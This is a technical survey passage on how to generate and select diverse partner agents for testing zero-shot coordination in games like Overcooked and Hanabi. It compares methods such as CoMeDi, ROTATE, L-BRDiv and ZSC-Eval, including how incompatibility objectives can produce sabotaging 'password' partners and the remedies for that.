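This is 0 if all partners produce the same trajectories equally often, and reaches its maximum of $\log n$ if no two partners ever produce the same one. TrajeDi also trains one extra agent, $b$, as a common best response to the whole set. Leaving out a discount factor inside the divergence, the quantity it maximises, as given in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), is

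$$J(b,b) + \alpha\, JSD(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(b,\pi_i) + J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big]$$

The term $J(b,\pi_i)$ rewards partners for adapting to $b$, as well as $b$ for adapting to them. This helps if the goal is to train $b$, but it is a disadvantage in a test pool because it discourages partners that would make conflicting demands on one agent.

*Maximum entropy population-based training*, or MEP, looks at actions one situation at a time. *PECAN* (2023) describes it as maximising the entropy of the population. If $\bar\pi(a\mid s)$ is the average probability, over all partners, of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the population entropy there is

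$$H(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid s)\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

Population entropy is high when the partners, taken together, spread their choices over many actions. This can happen because the partners differ from one another or because each acts at random. Suppose two cooks reach a junction. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the population entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If both toss a coin, it is also $\log 2$, although they follow the same policy. Population entropy equals the average entropy of the individual partners plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action choices, and only the divergence measures how much the partners differ. Because MEP also rewards high returns, partners can't act randomly where that would greatly reduce returns, but they can where the choice of action makes little difference.

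A more basic problem with both measures is that they can count partners as different when the differences don't affect how well they work with others. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates this with two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. Their trajectories may never coincide, so the divergence between them can reach its maximum. Yet if the pairs exchanged a cook, the soup would arrive just as fast. A focal agent that works well with one pair will probably work well with the other, so including both in a test pool adds little.

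Sarkar and colleagues built a game called Blind Bandits to show how badly training for statistical difference can fail. Two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's moves. Many conventions lead to a reward called S, and they all work with one another. Only one convention leads to the other reward, G, and it works with none of the S conventions. Training for statistical difference typically fills the pool with S conventions, since there are more ways to differ while reaching S. The pool then looks varied but leaves out the one partner that would require an agent to play differently.

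*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) offers some evidence that the choice between such measures matters little. Its method trains a population of agents alongside a population of partners. Replacing a divergence between actions with TrajeDi's divergence between trajectories left performance about the same. The experiment compares only two statistical measures, so it doesn't show that all ways of encouraging variety are equally good.

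Developers can also get different behaviour by rewarding partners for different things, such as with a small bonus for each onion in the pot. The 2026 paper on sparse rewards trains a separate TrajeDi population for each of several reward variants. But someone has to specify the range of possible bonuses, which brings back some of the manual work that training was supposed to remove. Sarkar and colleagues think specifying this range may be impractical in complex games.

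### Rewarding partners who don't fit together

Cross-play, which pairs partners from different training runs, may be a better measure of how much they differ, as the swapped cooks suggest. If two partners play well together, their differences don't matter much for the task. If they play badly, each needs something the other doesn't provide. A method can therefore reward partners for a high return with copies of themselves and a low return in cross-play.

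*LIPO*, which Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul published in 2023, works this way. So does *CoMeDi*, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, which adds partners one at a time. Without the safeguard that distinguishes CoMeDi, the objective for the $n$-th partner is to maximise

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha \max_{k<n} J(\pi_n,\pi_k)$$

The second term uses the earlier partner that works best with the new one, so the new partner must be incompatible with every partner in the pool, not just most of them.

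Sarkar and colleagues derive this objective from a simple goal. Take every partner that might turn up at test time, match it with the pool member that suits it best, and average the returns. Adding $\pi_n$ to the pool can't lower this average, and it raises the average by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\,\big[J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \max_{k<n} J(\pi_n,\pi_k)\big]$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability that a partner like $\pi_n$ turns up. If it does, the best match used to earn $\max_k J(\pi_n,\pi_k)$ and now earns at least $J(\pi_n,\pi_n)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the objective is the expression in the brackets. The training leaves out $p(\pi_n)$, because nobody knows it.

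The objective works as intended in Blind Bandits. Once the first partner has learned an S convention, a partner using any other S convention earns as much with the first partner as with a copy of itself, so it scores zero. A partner using the G convention keeps its full score, and the second partner consistently learned G in ten independent trials.

This approach takes more computing time because each new partner has to play with the earlier ones throughout its training. For both LIPO and CoMeDi, computing time grows with the square of the pool size. The original LIPO experiments used fewer than ten partners in all but the simplest games.

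### How low cross-play return breeds sabotage

Without $p(\pi_n)$, the objective does not distinguish between a partner who needs something different and one who ruins the game on purpose. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game with two conventions in which this problem is easy to calculate.

In each of five rounds, two players choose H, T or S (sabotage). They get 1 point if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, they get −1 and the game ends. Both players see all past moves.

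Suppose the pool already contains a partner who always plays H. The obvious addition is one who always plays T. Another candidate is the *password player*, which opens with T. If the other player also opened with T, the password player plays H from then on. Otherwise, it plays S in the second round.

| Candidate | Return with its own copy | Return with always-H | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | 5 | 5 | 0 |
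| Always T | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Password player | 5 | −1 | 6 |

The password player scores highest for any positive $\alpha$. Once two copies have exchanged the password, they use the same convention as the partner already in the pool. The objective therefore selects a player that adds only a password and sabotage when the password is missing, rather than the player that adds a new convention.

Sarkar and colleagues describe how the same thing can happen in a kitchen game. A cook starts by putting a plate in a strange place, where a copy of itself would pick it up. If the plate stays there, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and sabotages the game. Sarkar and colleagues call such signals *handshakes*. Knight, Harper and colleagues found similar handshakes in the prisoner's dilemma, but those protected strategies in a competitive game. In a cooperative game there is nothing to protect, and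 the behaviour exists only because training rewarded it.

A test pool containing such partners would give misleading results. A focal agent can't know the password, so it scores badly however well it cooperates. The best-response comparison from Wang, Zhang and colleagues doesn't fix this, because the password player has an excellent best response, a copy of itself. The focal agent's low return therefore looks like a failure to adapt.

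### Two remedies

CoMeDi's safeguard is *mixed play*. Each mixed-play episode starts with a stretch of random length in which the program picks actions for both players from either self-play or cross-play. After that, the partner plays with its own copy, and only this second part counts. With $\pi^*$ for the most compatible earlier partner and $J_M$ for the mixed-play return, the full objective is to maximise

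$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

Suppose the program picks the cross-play moves, T against H, in the first round of a mixed-play episode and then puts the player's copy in the other seat. The password player sees that the password failed and plays S, which earns −1. The always-T player keeps playing T with its copy and earns 4 in the remaining rounds. If every mixed-play episode went like this, with $\alpha = 1$ the password player's total would be $6-\beta$ and the always-T player's $5+4\beta$, so the always-T player would win once $\beta$ exceeded 0.2. A player that sabotages cross-play can't safely wait for a later round either, because the switch to self-play may come at any point.

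Sarkar and colleagues tested the remedy in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions and score if they land on the same one. Both must move at every step, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first partner they trained scored 1.368 with a script that prefers moving right and 0.384 with one that prefers moving left, so a useful second partner would work well with the script that prefers left.

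| Weight on mixed play ($\beta$) | Self-play | Cross-play with first partner | Games with a step off the line | With left-leaning script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed play, the second partner had the lowest cross-play return and was the least useful of the four. In 16% of its cross-play games, a player stepped off the line. Its signals also lost it some points in self-play, so it scored below the perfect 2. A small mixed-play weight, $\beta$, stopped players from stepping off the line, and a weight of 0.5 gave a partner with a perfect self-play score and the best fit with the left-leaning script. With a weight of 1, the partner repeated the first convention in 24% of games. Mixed play therefore works only if someone tunes $\beta$, and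 the right value depends on the game. Sarkar and colleagues used 1 in Overcooked.

Twenty-five people then played in the ring-shaped kitchen with agents trained on the resulting pools. The average score was 3.68 with the agent trained on the CoMeDi pool, 2.48 with one whose pool came from the same method without mixed play, 2.24 with one whose pool came from a statistical method, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. People playing with an expert human averaged 3.25. The first two agents differ only in $\beta$, so the gap between them is fairly good evidence that mixed play produces better training partners.

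Some good training partners may be unrealistic test partners, though. Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which of the pool's eight conventions best matched the situations that came up with human players. Three of the eight were almost never the best match. Of the 25 people, 20 mostly followed the first convention, which was plain self-play, while three followed the eighth and two followed the third. The search for incompatible partners found conventions that some people use, along with several that these people didn't.

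*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for games with hidden information. In Hanabi, a saboteur can end the game early by playing cards that don't fit. The remedy, as Sarkar and colleagues describe it, is *belief reinterpretation*, which takes what a partner has observed in cross-play and constructs a fictitious history in which self-play would have led to the same observations. This is possible because players can't see their own cards, so the same observations are compatible with many deals. A strange move then no longer proves that the other player is a stranger, since a copy might have made the same move under a different deal. A player that sabotages therefore risks ruining a game with its own copy.

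Sarkar and colleagues consider reinterpreting hidden cards very effective in Hanabi. The technique doesn't help in the usual version of Overcooked, where both cooks see everything. Mixed play doesn't require hidden information.

### Teammates aimed at the focal agent's weaknesses

LIPO and CoMeDi make partners that are incompatible with one another, without any regard to the agent that will eventually play with them. ROTATE brings that agent into the process. Wang, Nativi and colleagues train each new teammate to maximise the focal agent's *cooperative regret*, which is the return it misses by not being the teammate's best response. For focal agent $f$, teammate $j$ and a situation $s$ from which play continues,

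$$CR(f,j,s) = V(s \mid j, BR(j)) - V(s \mid j, f)$$

where $V(s \mid j, k)$ is the return that $j$ and $k$ can expect from $s$ onwards.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the focal agent stays fixed while the program trains a new teammate that exposes the focal agent's weaknesses, together with a best response to that teammate. In the second, the program adds the teammate to a collection and trains the focal agent with teammates drawn uniformly from it. Without the collection, the focal agent can forget how to work with earlier teammates. Removing the collection lowered returns with test partners in all but one of the paper's tasks.

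Measuring regret only from the start of the game would bring the sabotage problem back. Against a focal agent that always plays H, the always-T player produces a regret of 5 and the password player a regret of 6, the same figures as before. An obvious fix is to require *competence*, meaning that the teammate does well with its best response. Wang, Nativi and colleagues prove that adding this return to the objective with weight $\lambda$ guarantees that any optimal teammate earns, with its best response, at least

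$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R^{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}R^{\min}$$

where $R^{\max}$ is the most that any teammate could earn with its best response and $R^{\min}$ is the least that any could earn with the focal agent. In the small game these are 5 and −1, so $\lambda = 1$ guarantees a return of 2. But the password player earns 5 with its copy, so it passes this check easily.

ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from situations in the middle of the game as well. It collects situations that the teammate reaches with the focal agent (cross-play, XP) and with its best response (self-play, SP), and maximises

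$$\mathbb{E}_{XP}[CR] + \mathbb{E}_{SP}[CR] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{XP}[V(s \mid j,BR(j))] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{SP}[V(s \mid j,BR(j))]$$

After a first round of T against H, the password player is about to play S, so no partner can get more than −1. The focal agent also gets −1, so its regret is zero. With the always-T player, a suitable partner could still get 4 from that point while the focal agent gets nothing, so the regret is 4. Sabotage now gains nothing in that situation, because it also lowers what the best possible partner could get.

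Wang, Nativi and colleagues checked this in all 341 situations in which the small game has not ended. When they measured regret only from the start, the last teammate was almost certain to sabotage in more than a third of these situations. With ROTATE, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in all of them.

Lauffer and colleagues (2025) propose requiring every teammate to be a best response to some partner. Wang, Nativi and colleagues point out that such a teammate can still sabotage play in situations the partner never reaches. The password player is an example, because it is a best response to a copy of itself.

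The same behaviour can also have an innocent cause. Wang, Nativi and colleagues imagine a robot chef that stops for safety whenever someone comes too close, and then blocks a narrow kitchen for the rest of the episode. Training for regret could produce the same policy. They therefore define sabotage as something an objective encourages, whatever the resulting policy looks like. So blocking the kitchen isn't enough reason for an evaluator to disqualify a partner. The focal agent needs to cope with safety stops if they are common where it will work.

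### Which pool trains the best agent?

ROTATE was tested on the five original Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, and had the highest average return in five of these six tasks. In the remaining task, a kitchen where each cook can work alone, training with teammates that simply minimise the focal agent's return worked best. CoMeDi was the strongest of the older methods. Fictitious co-play did especially well with test partners from ordinary training runs with different seeds, which are similar to the partners in its own training pool.

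A newer comparison in *PopGen* is less favorable to CoMeDi. It reports each agent's lowest return across the scripted test partners. In the rendezvous game, two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. In the predator-prey game, they can catch rabbits alone or stags together.

| Training pool | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, different seeds | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
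| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |

CoMeDi is far ahead in the rendezvous game, where success depends on matching the partner's convention, but comes last in foraging and predator-prey. Part of the difference may come from how the agents learned, since only the CoMeDi agent also trained to imitate its partners. Still, pushing partners further apart doesn't always produce a better pool, and it helps most in games where incompatible conventions are the main difficulty.

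### Why a pool that moves makes scores hard to compare

A pool that changes with the focal agent is useful in training because it keeps supplying partners the agent can't handle yet. But because each agent faces a different pool, the scores are nearly meaningless for comparing agents. If agent A averages 3 with teammates generated against A, and agent B averages 2 with teammates generated against B, B may still be the better cooperator, since its generator may have run longer or found a harder partner.

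In the ROTATE experiments, the focal agent's return with its own generated teammates rose as Wang, Nativi and colleagues raised the competence weights. In one kitchen, however, its return with the fixed test partners was highest at intermediate weights. The rising score reflected more cooperative teammates and was a poor measure of how the agent would do with strangers. For their main comparison, they used a fixed test pool of 9 to 13 partners per task, which consisted of scripted agents, ordinary trained agents and agents from a method that seeks partners with different best responses.

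Reporting regret instead of return doesn't solve the problem. The best responses are trained agents, so the regret is an estimate. Wang, Nativi and colleagues also point out that some regret may be unavoidable because, as in Axelrod's proof, one policy can't always be the best response to every partner.

An evaluator can still use a generator like ROTATE's to look for failures. To compare agents as well, the evaluator could run the generator against each one, merge the resulting partners into a single pool, freeze it, and test every agent with the whole pool. The comparison is fair only if the generator had the same budget for each agent. An agent added later has an advantage because the generator never searched for its weaknesses. The evaluator therefore has to run the generator against the new agent too, and retest the others with the partners it finds.

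## When do two partners test different skills?

Merging the partners that a generator finds for several agents can produce a large pool that tests only a few skills. Two partners can act very differently but require the same response from the agent, in which case the second tests no new skill.

### Partners with the same best responses

*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls two co-players *strategically equivalent* if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. In the paper's example, the focal agent chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the points in the table.

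| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A is the only best response to a partner who always plays C, always plays E, or switches between the two at random. Partners can mix C, D and E in infinitely many ways, but they fall into only three classes. A is the best response to those who play D less than half the time, B is the best response to those who play it more than half the time, and A and B do equally well against those who play it exactly half the time. A pool of one C player and one E player therefore can't show whether an agent would ever choose B, even though the two partners play differently.

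Two partners can share a best response without being equivalent. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, always defecting is a best response to both the constant cooperator and the constant defector. Suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection and then copies its partner's previous move, is also a best response to the constant defector, since it earns the maximum of 10. But with the constant cooperator it earns 32 of a possible 50. An evaluator who dropped the cooperator because the two partners share a best response could no longer tell suspicious tit for tat from an agent that always defects.

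An evaluator may also want a partner for reasons unrelated to best responses. For example, to test whether an agent exploits a partner that never retaliates, the evaluator needs such a partner in the pool, even if the same reply also earns the most points against other partners there.

Lauffer and colleagues also worked out the classes for some short, simplified Overcooked tasks. In one, the cooks have to put a tomato in the pot and an onion exactly one step later. If they can see each other, the task has two classes, depending on who fetches the tomato. If the pot blocks their view, it has six, because they also have to agree in advance on one of three times to add the tomato. Another task, set in a ring-shaped kitchen, only requires the cooks to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot within 11 steps. It has a single class. The cooks can divide the ingredients, choose a pot and walk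 around the counter in various ways, but each can watch the other and respond.

A single class means only that one reply suits every partner in it. Self-play training may not find that reply, so this result need not conflict with Carroll and colleagues' finding that self-play agents kept colliding with people in a ring-shaped kitchen. The calculation also covers only partners who play optimally and react to what they see, which excludes a cook who walks clockwise whatever happens.

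Lauffer and colleagues conclude that an Overcooked agent needs to know about its partner in advance only in the rare case where both cooks must commit at the same moment to plans that may conflict. They think this explains why Strouse and colleagues could train agents without human data that still work well with people. It also means that even a varied pool of partners can't test a skill that the kitchen doesn't require.

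### The minimum coverage set

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, ask how many different replies a game requires. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner. A *minimum coverage set* $M$ is a coverage set that would stop being one if it lost any member:

$$\forall j \in \Pi:\; M \cap BR(j) \neq \emptyset, \qquad \forall \pi \in M:\; M \setminus \{\pi\} \text{ is not a coverage set}$$

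Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies a partner could follow, and $BR(j)$ is the set of all best responses to $j$, not just one. The members of $M$ are replies. To build a pool, a developer takes each reply in $M$ and picks one partner that requires it.

One of the paper's test games has a minimum coverage set that is easy to work out. Two agents each walk to a corner of a grid, and both earn points based on which two corners they reach. Neither can see where the other is going.

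| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The set has four members, one for each corner. The focal agent needs to go to A with a partner who always goes there, and also with one who goes there 55% of the time and to each other corner 15% of the time. If the partner is equally likely to go to A or B, the best reply is to go to a corner that the partner never visits, because going to C earns 6 points for certain, while going to A earns 5 on average.

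Rahman and colleagues tested agents in this game with 15 scripted partners. Some always went to the same corner, some had a favourite, and some went to the nearest or farthest corner. The four replies are enough for all of them, but a failure to adapt is much easier to see with just the four partners who have a fixed corner. With those four, an agent that always goes to A averages 5.5 points, while the best replies average 9. With all 15, the same agent still averages 5.5 if the starting positions make the corners equally likely, but the best replies would average only 6.9.

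### How L-BRDiv looks for missing replies

Rewarding partners for low cross-play returns doesn't always produce a partner for every corner. LIPO's objective adds up each partner's return with its intended partner and subtracts $\alpha$ times the cross-play returns. A pool with one partner per corner scores $36 - 48\alpha$. A pool with two partners who go to A and two who go to B scores $40 - 40\alpha$, which is higher for any positive $\alpha$. The partners for C and D lower the score because they earn less with their intended partners and do moderately well with the others. A related method, BRDiv, has the same problem.

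CoMeDi's objective, which compares a new partner only with the most compatible earlier one, does better here. If the pool already has partners for A and B, another partner for A scores $10 - 10\alpha$ and a partner for C scores $8 - 6\alpha$, so the partner for C scores higher when $\alpha$ exceeds one half. But someone still has to choose $\alpha$, and the right value depends on the payoffs.

*L-BRDiv*, the method Rahman and colleagues propose, replaces the single weight $\alpha$ with a set of constraints. It trains $K$ partners $c_1, \dots, c_K$ together with $K$ replies $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and maximises $\sum_i R(r_i, c_i)$, subject to two conditions for every $i \neq k$:

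$$R(r_i, c_i) \ge R(r_k, c_i) + \tau, \qquad R(r_i, c_i) \ge R(r_i, c_k) + \tau$$

Each partner must score at least $\tau$ more with its own reply than with any other reply, and each reply must score at least $\tau$ more with its own partner than with any other partner. Two partners who both go to A break these rules because the reply to one works just as well with the other. A pool with one partner per corner satisfies them with $\tau = 0.5$, the margin used in this game.

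Each constraint has its own weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The program raises the weight while the policies violate the constraint and lowers it towards zero once they satisfy it. In the experiments, all the weights ended at zero, so the policies had met every constraint.

L-BRDiv found all four replies in the corner game. In a repeated game with three actions, it found all three, while BRDiv and LIPO found two. The hardest test was a foraging game in which two agents have to collect three objects in the same order, with six possible orders. L-BRDiv found five orders in three of its four training runs and four in the remaining one, more than either competitor. Agents trained with its partners also scored significantly higher with scripted test partners in these three games. In a fourth game, a corner game with the same reward for every matching corner and none for mismatches, all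 three methods found every reply and BRDiv's agent scored slightly higher than the others.

These games are small, and the researchers knew the right answers. They set $K$ to 3, 4, 4 and 6, exactly the number of replies each game requires, which an evaluator wouldn't know for a new game. They also set $\tau$ to values from 0.1 to 1, so L-BRDiv removes only some of the tuning.

The rule that a reply must do best with its own partner can also be too strict for testing. Suppose a weak partner requires an unusual reply that scores only 3 points with it but would score 6 with an easier partner. L-BRDiv would reject the weak partner and its reply as a pair, even if an agent without that reply would score nothing with the weak partner, which would make the partner very useful for finding failures.

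L-BRDiv doesn't exclude saboteurs either. The issue didn't arise in the experiments because agents couldn't see their partners' moves, which made passwords impossible. Rahman and colleagues argue that a general method should keep saboteurs, since real teammates might behave that way.

But covering every possible partner soon becomes impractical as games get longer. In ROTATE's five-round game, where players try to match each other's choice of H or T, a partner could follow any of $2^5 = 32$ fixed sequences. Each sequence requires a different reply, because the focal agent has to match every move before seeing it. A minimum coverage set for this game has at least 32 members, and with 20 rounds it would have more than a million. A usable test pool therefore has to limit which partners it tries to cover.

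### Partners made from rewards for events

ZSC-Eval, the testing toolkit by Wang and colleagues, sets this limit through rewards. The evaluator lists events that can happen in the game, such as picking up an onion, and gives a partner bonuses or penalties for some of them on top of the game's own reward $r$:

$$r_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_e w_e\, \phi_e(s,a)$$

Here $\phi_e$ is 1 if event $e$ happens at that step and 0 otherwise, and $w_e$ is the bonus or penalty. In the experiments, each weight had to be between -20 and 20, and at most three could be nonzero. One cook might get 10 extra points for each onion it picks up, and another might lose 20 for each soup it delivers. A delivery normally earns both cooks 20 points, so the second cook gains nothing by delivering a soup itself but gains 20 when its partner delivers one. It therefore has good reason to leave deliveries to its partner.

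Wang and colleagues include the game's reward to discourage sabotage, and limit the weights to rule out strange behaviour. The safeguard is incomplete because the design also allows partners for whom the game's reward counts a tenth as much, so that a delivery is worth 2 points while an onion may be worth 10. The toolkit also discards any candidate that can't complete a single delivery with its best response.

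Each candidate trains with a second agent that learns the best response to it. The candidate receives the modified reward, the second agent receives only the game's reward, and both learn until neither could gain much by changing its behavior while the other's stayed the same. This produced up to 194 candidates per kitchen. Many have similar conventions, so the toolkit tests agents with only a selection of them.

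### Selection by determinant

ZSC-Eval chooses partners by comparing their best responses. For each best response $i$, the program records how often each event happens in an average episode, which gives a list of numbers $\theta_i$. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product of their lists, $K_{ik} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_k$, and the *best-response diversity* of a set of partners $P$ is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities:

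$$\text{BR-Div}(P) = \det(K_P)$$

For two lists, the determinant is $\lVert\theta_1\rVert^2 \lVert\theta_2\rVert^2 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)^2$. Suppose the only events are fetching an onion and fetching a dish, and we rescale the counts so that each list has Euclidean norm 1. Three best responses might then have the lists $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$.

| Pair | Dot product | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
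| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| $(0,1)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Any of them and its duplicate | 1 | 0 |

The determinant is highest for the two partners who divide their work most differently, and it is zero for two partners with identical lists. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) explains that the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two lists, treated as vectors, or the squared volume for larger sets.

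There are usually too many sets to check them all. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses the same criterion to choose 12 of 60 candidates in a version of Overcooked, and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose them. ZSC-Eval draws sets at random, with probabilities proportional to their determinants (a *determinantal point process*), and keeps the best one it draws.

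Wang and colleagues report that choosing partners this way leads to more varied best responses than choosing them by the partners' own behaviour. This is expected, because they measured variety with the same determinant they used to select the partners. Their plots of event counts are somewhat better evidence. In these plots, self-play populations trained with MEP learn similar behaviour despite different seeds, settings and network designs, while the partners ZSC-Eval selects are much more spread out.

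The determinant limits the size of the pool because it is zero for any set with more members than there are events. The three best responses in the example are all different, but their determinant is zero because three lists of two numbers lie in a plane and enclose no volume. An evaluator who wants to select 20 partners this way must therefore count at least 20 events. *Low-Rank Factorization of Determinantal Point Processes* describes the same limit in recommendation, where any set with more items than features has zero probability. Even below that limit, the determinant can fall to zero if one list is a combination of the others, as Wang and colleagues suspect happened in some of their larger sets.

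The other problem is that raw counts reward activity as well as difference. If the best responses $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ did everything three times as often, their determinant would rise from 0.36 to 29.16, far above the 1 scored by the slower pair with nothing in common. Wang and colleagues note that the selected partners use the counter more often and present this as a sign of diversity, but a bias towards busy best responses could have the same effect. Dividing each list by its vector length would remove the bias, but a fast cook and a slow cook with the same habits would then look identical.

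Event counts are also an imperfect guide to whether two best responses are interchangeable, because the two may do different things and still work equally well with both partners, like the cooks in Sarkar and colleagues' example who walk different routes. To check, an evaluator can pair each best response with every selected partner. If the best response to one partner scores nearly as well with a second partner as that partner's own best response does, and vice versa, the two partners test much the same skill. With 15 partners, this takes 225 pairings and no further training.

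After selecting the partners, ZSC-Eval adds an earlier checkpoint of each one, taken when its return with the best response was about half the final value. This varies the partners' skill, as the checkpoints in fictitious co-play do. But ZSC-Eval doesn't apply the determinant test to these checkpoints, so some may have the same best response as the finished partner.

### Scoring against the best response

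To score a focal agent $f$, ZSC-Eval divides its return with each partner by the return of that partner's approximate best response. Wang and colleagues call the combined result *best-response proximity*, or BR-Prox:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(f) = \operatorname{IQM}_j \left[ \frac{R(f,j)}{R(BR(j),j)} \right]$$

IQM stands for *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest.

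The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide failures. Suppose an agent scores 0 with five of 20 partners and 0.8 with the other 15. The five zeros make up the bottom quarter, which the interquartile mean excludes, so it is 0.8, while the plain mean is 0.6. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, but that leaves out the same five partners. An evaluator looking for failures should report every ratio, or at least the lowest.

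As with regret, a ratio below 1 doesn't always mean the focal agent made a mistake, because it has to find out during the episode what its partner will do. The ratio also doesn't show whether high returns were possible with that partner. *CooT*, which selects its test partners with ZSC-Eval's method, therefore also lists the return of each best response.

### Does the ranking match people's results?

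Wang and colleagues compared ZSC-Eval's rankings with results from 145 people who each played one-minute rounds with seven agents in two ring-shaped kitchens. The published comparison covers five of the training algorithms: plain self-play, fictitious co-play, MEP, COLE and HSP. COLE evolves its population during training, and HSP (hidden-utility self-play) trains with partners that have event-based rewards. The table shows the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

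| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE came first and HSP fourth with self-play partners, but the two swapped places with human partners. ZSC-Eval ranked all five algorithms in the same order as the human tests. This supports the argument against using only self-play partners, but five algorithms and two kitchens are too few to prove much more. The self-play agent came last with every type of test partner, so the rankings differ only in the order of the other four, and a random order of four would match the human one once in 24 tries on average. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval and the model of human play gave the same ranking, so any evidence that ZSC-Eval is better than that model comes from Counter Circuit alone.

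HSP may also have an advantage because its training partners are made in almost the same way as ZSC-Eval's test partners, with differences in how the developers limit the rewards and select the partners. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap elsewhere in the paper. HSP ranked first in 48% of their Overcooked comparisons. People also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, so its lead can't all be due to overlap, but in Coordination Ring it ranked second in ZSC-Eval and third among people.

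Newer studies haven't settled whether tests with artificial partners predict results with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results separately for cross-play, models of human play and real human partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) plans a human study to test whether cross-play rankings hold with people.

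### Expert partners, harder kitchens and football

Wang and colleagues also split the test partners at the median of their self-play returns. The algorithms had lower BR-Prox scores with the more skilled half, and larger training populations helped less there. They suspect that the algorithms don't generate enough different skilled partners to train with. Some of the gap may have a simpler explanation. In kitchens where one cook can do everything, the best response to a weak partner is close to working alone, which any competent agent can do. A skilled partner contributes more, so an agent loses more by coordinating badly with it.

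The kitchen also matters. In two of the four older layouts, the algorithms performed similarly, and even self-play did well. The differences were larger in new layouts where the cooks pass items in both directions or share a corridor wide enough for only one cook, and in versions with several recipes.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, to see whether it works beyond cooking. The focal agent was one of three attackers trying to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Its partners had bonuses or penalties for passing, catching the ball and shooting. The best agents averaged only 0.40 goals per episode, but their BR-Prox was about 0.8, so the best responses didn't score many more.

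The self-play agent had a BR-Prox of 0.20, and the others ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. The 95% confidence intervals of the top five overlap heavily, and even the lowest extends to 0.84. The football test therefore shows that the method can run with more than two players and can identify a very poor teammate, but it doesn't establish how the better ones rank.

The main limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge is the list of events. Someone who understands the game has to write it, it can't include everything that might matter, and rewards for events may not capture how real partners behave. ZSC-Eval uses the events both to create the partners and to measure how much their best responses differ, so a gap in the list affects both steps. If the list omits waiting for a partner to pass through a narrow passage, no candidate gets a reward for waiting, and a best response that waits may look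 the same as one that doesn't.

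## How can game-theoretic analysis build and weigh a pool?

Game-theoretic methods compare policies by the returns they earn with one another, so they don't need a list of events. The same returns can guide the search for new partners and set each partner's weight.

### Treating a whole policy as one move

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* treats a complete policy as a single move in a smaller game. The analyst picks a few policies, simulates every combination many times, and puts the average returns in a table.

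Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, illustrate this with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder uses one of three policies, which always bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the bidder's winnings. That makes 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct, since it doesn't matter which bidder uses which policy. They simulated each distinct combination 10,000 times.

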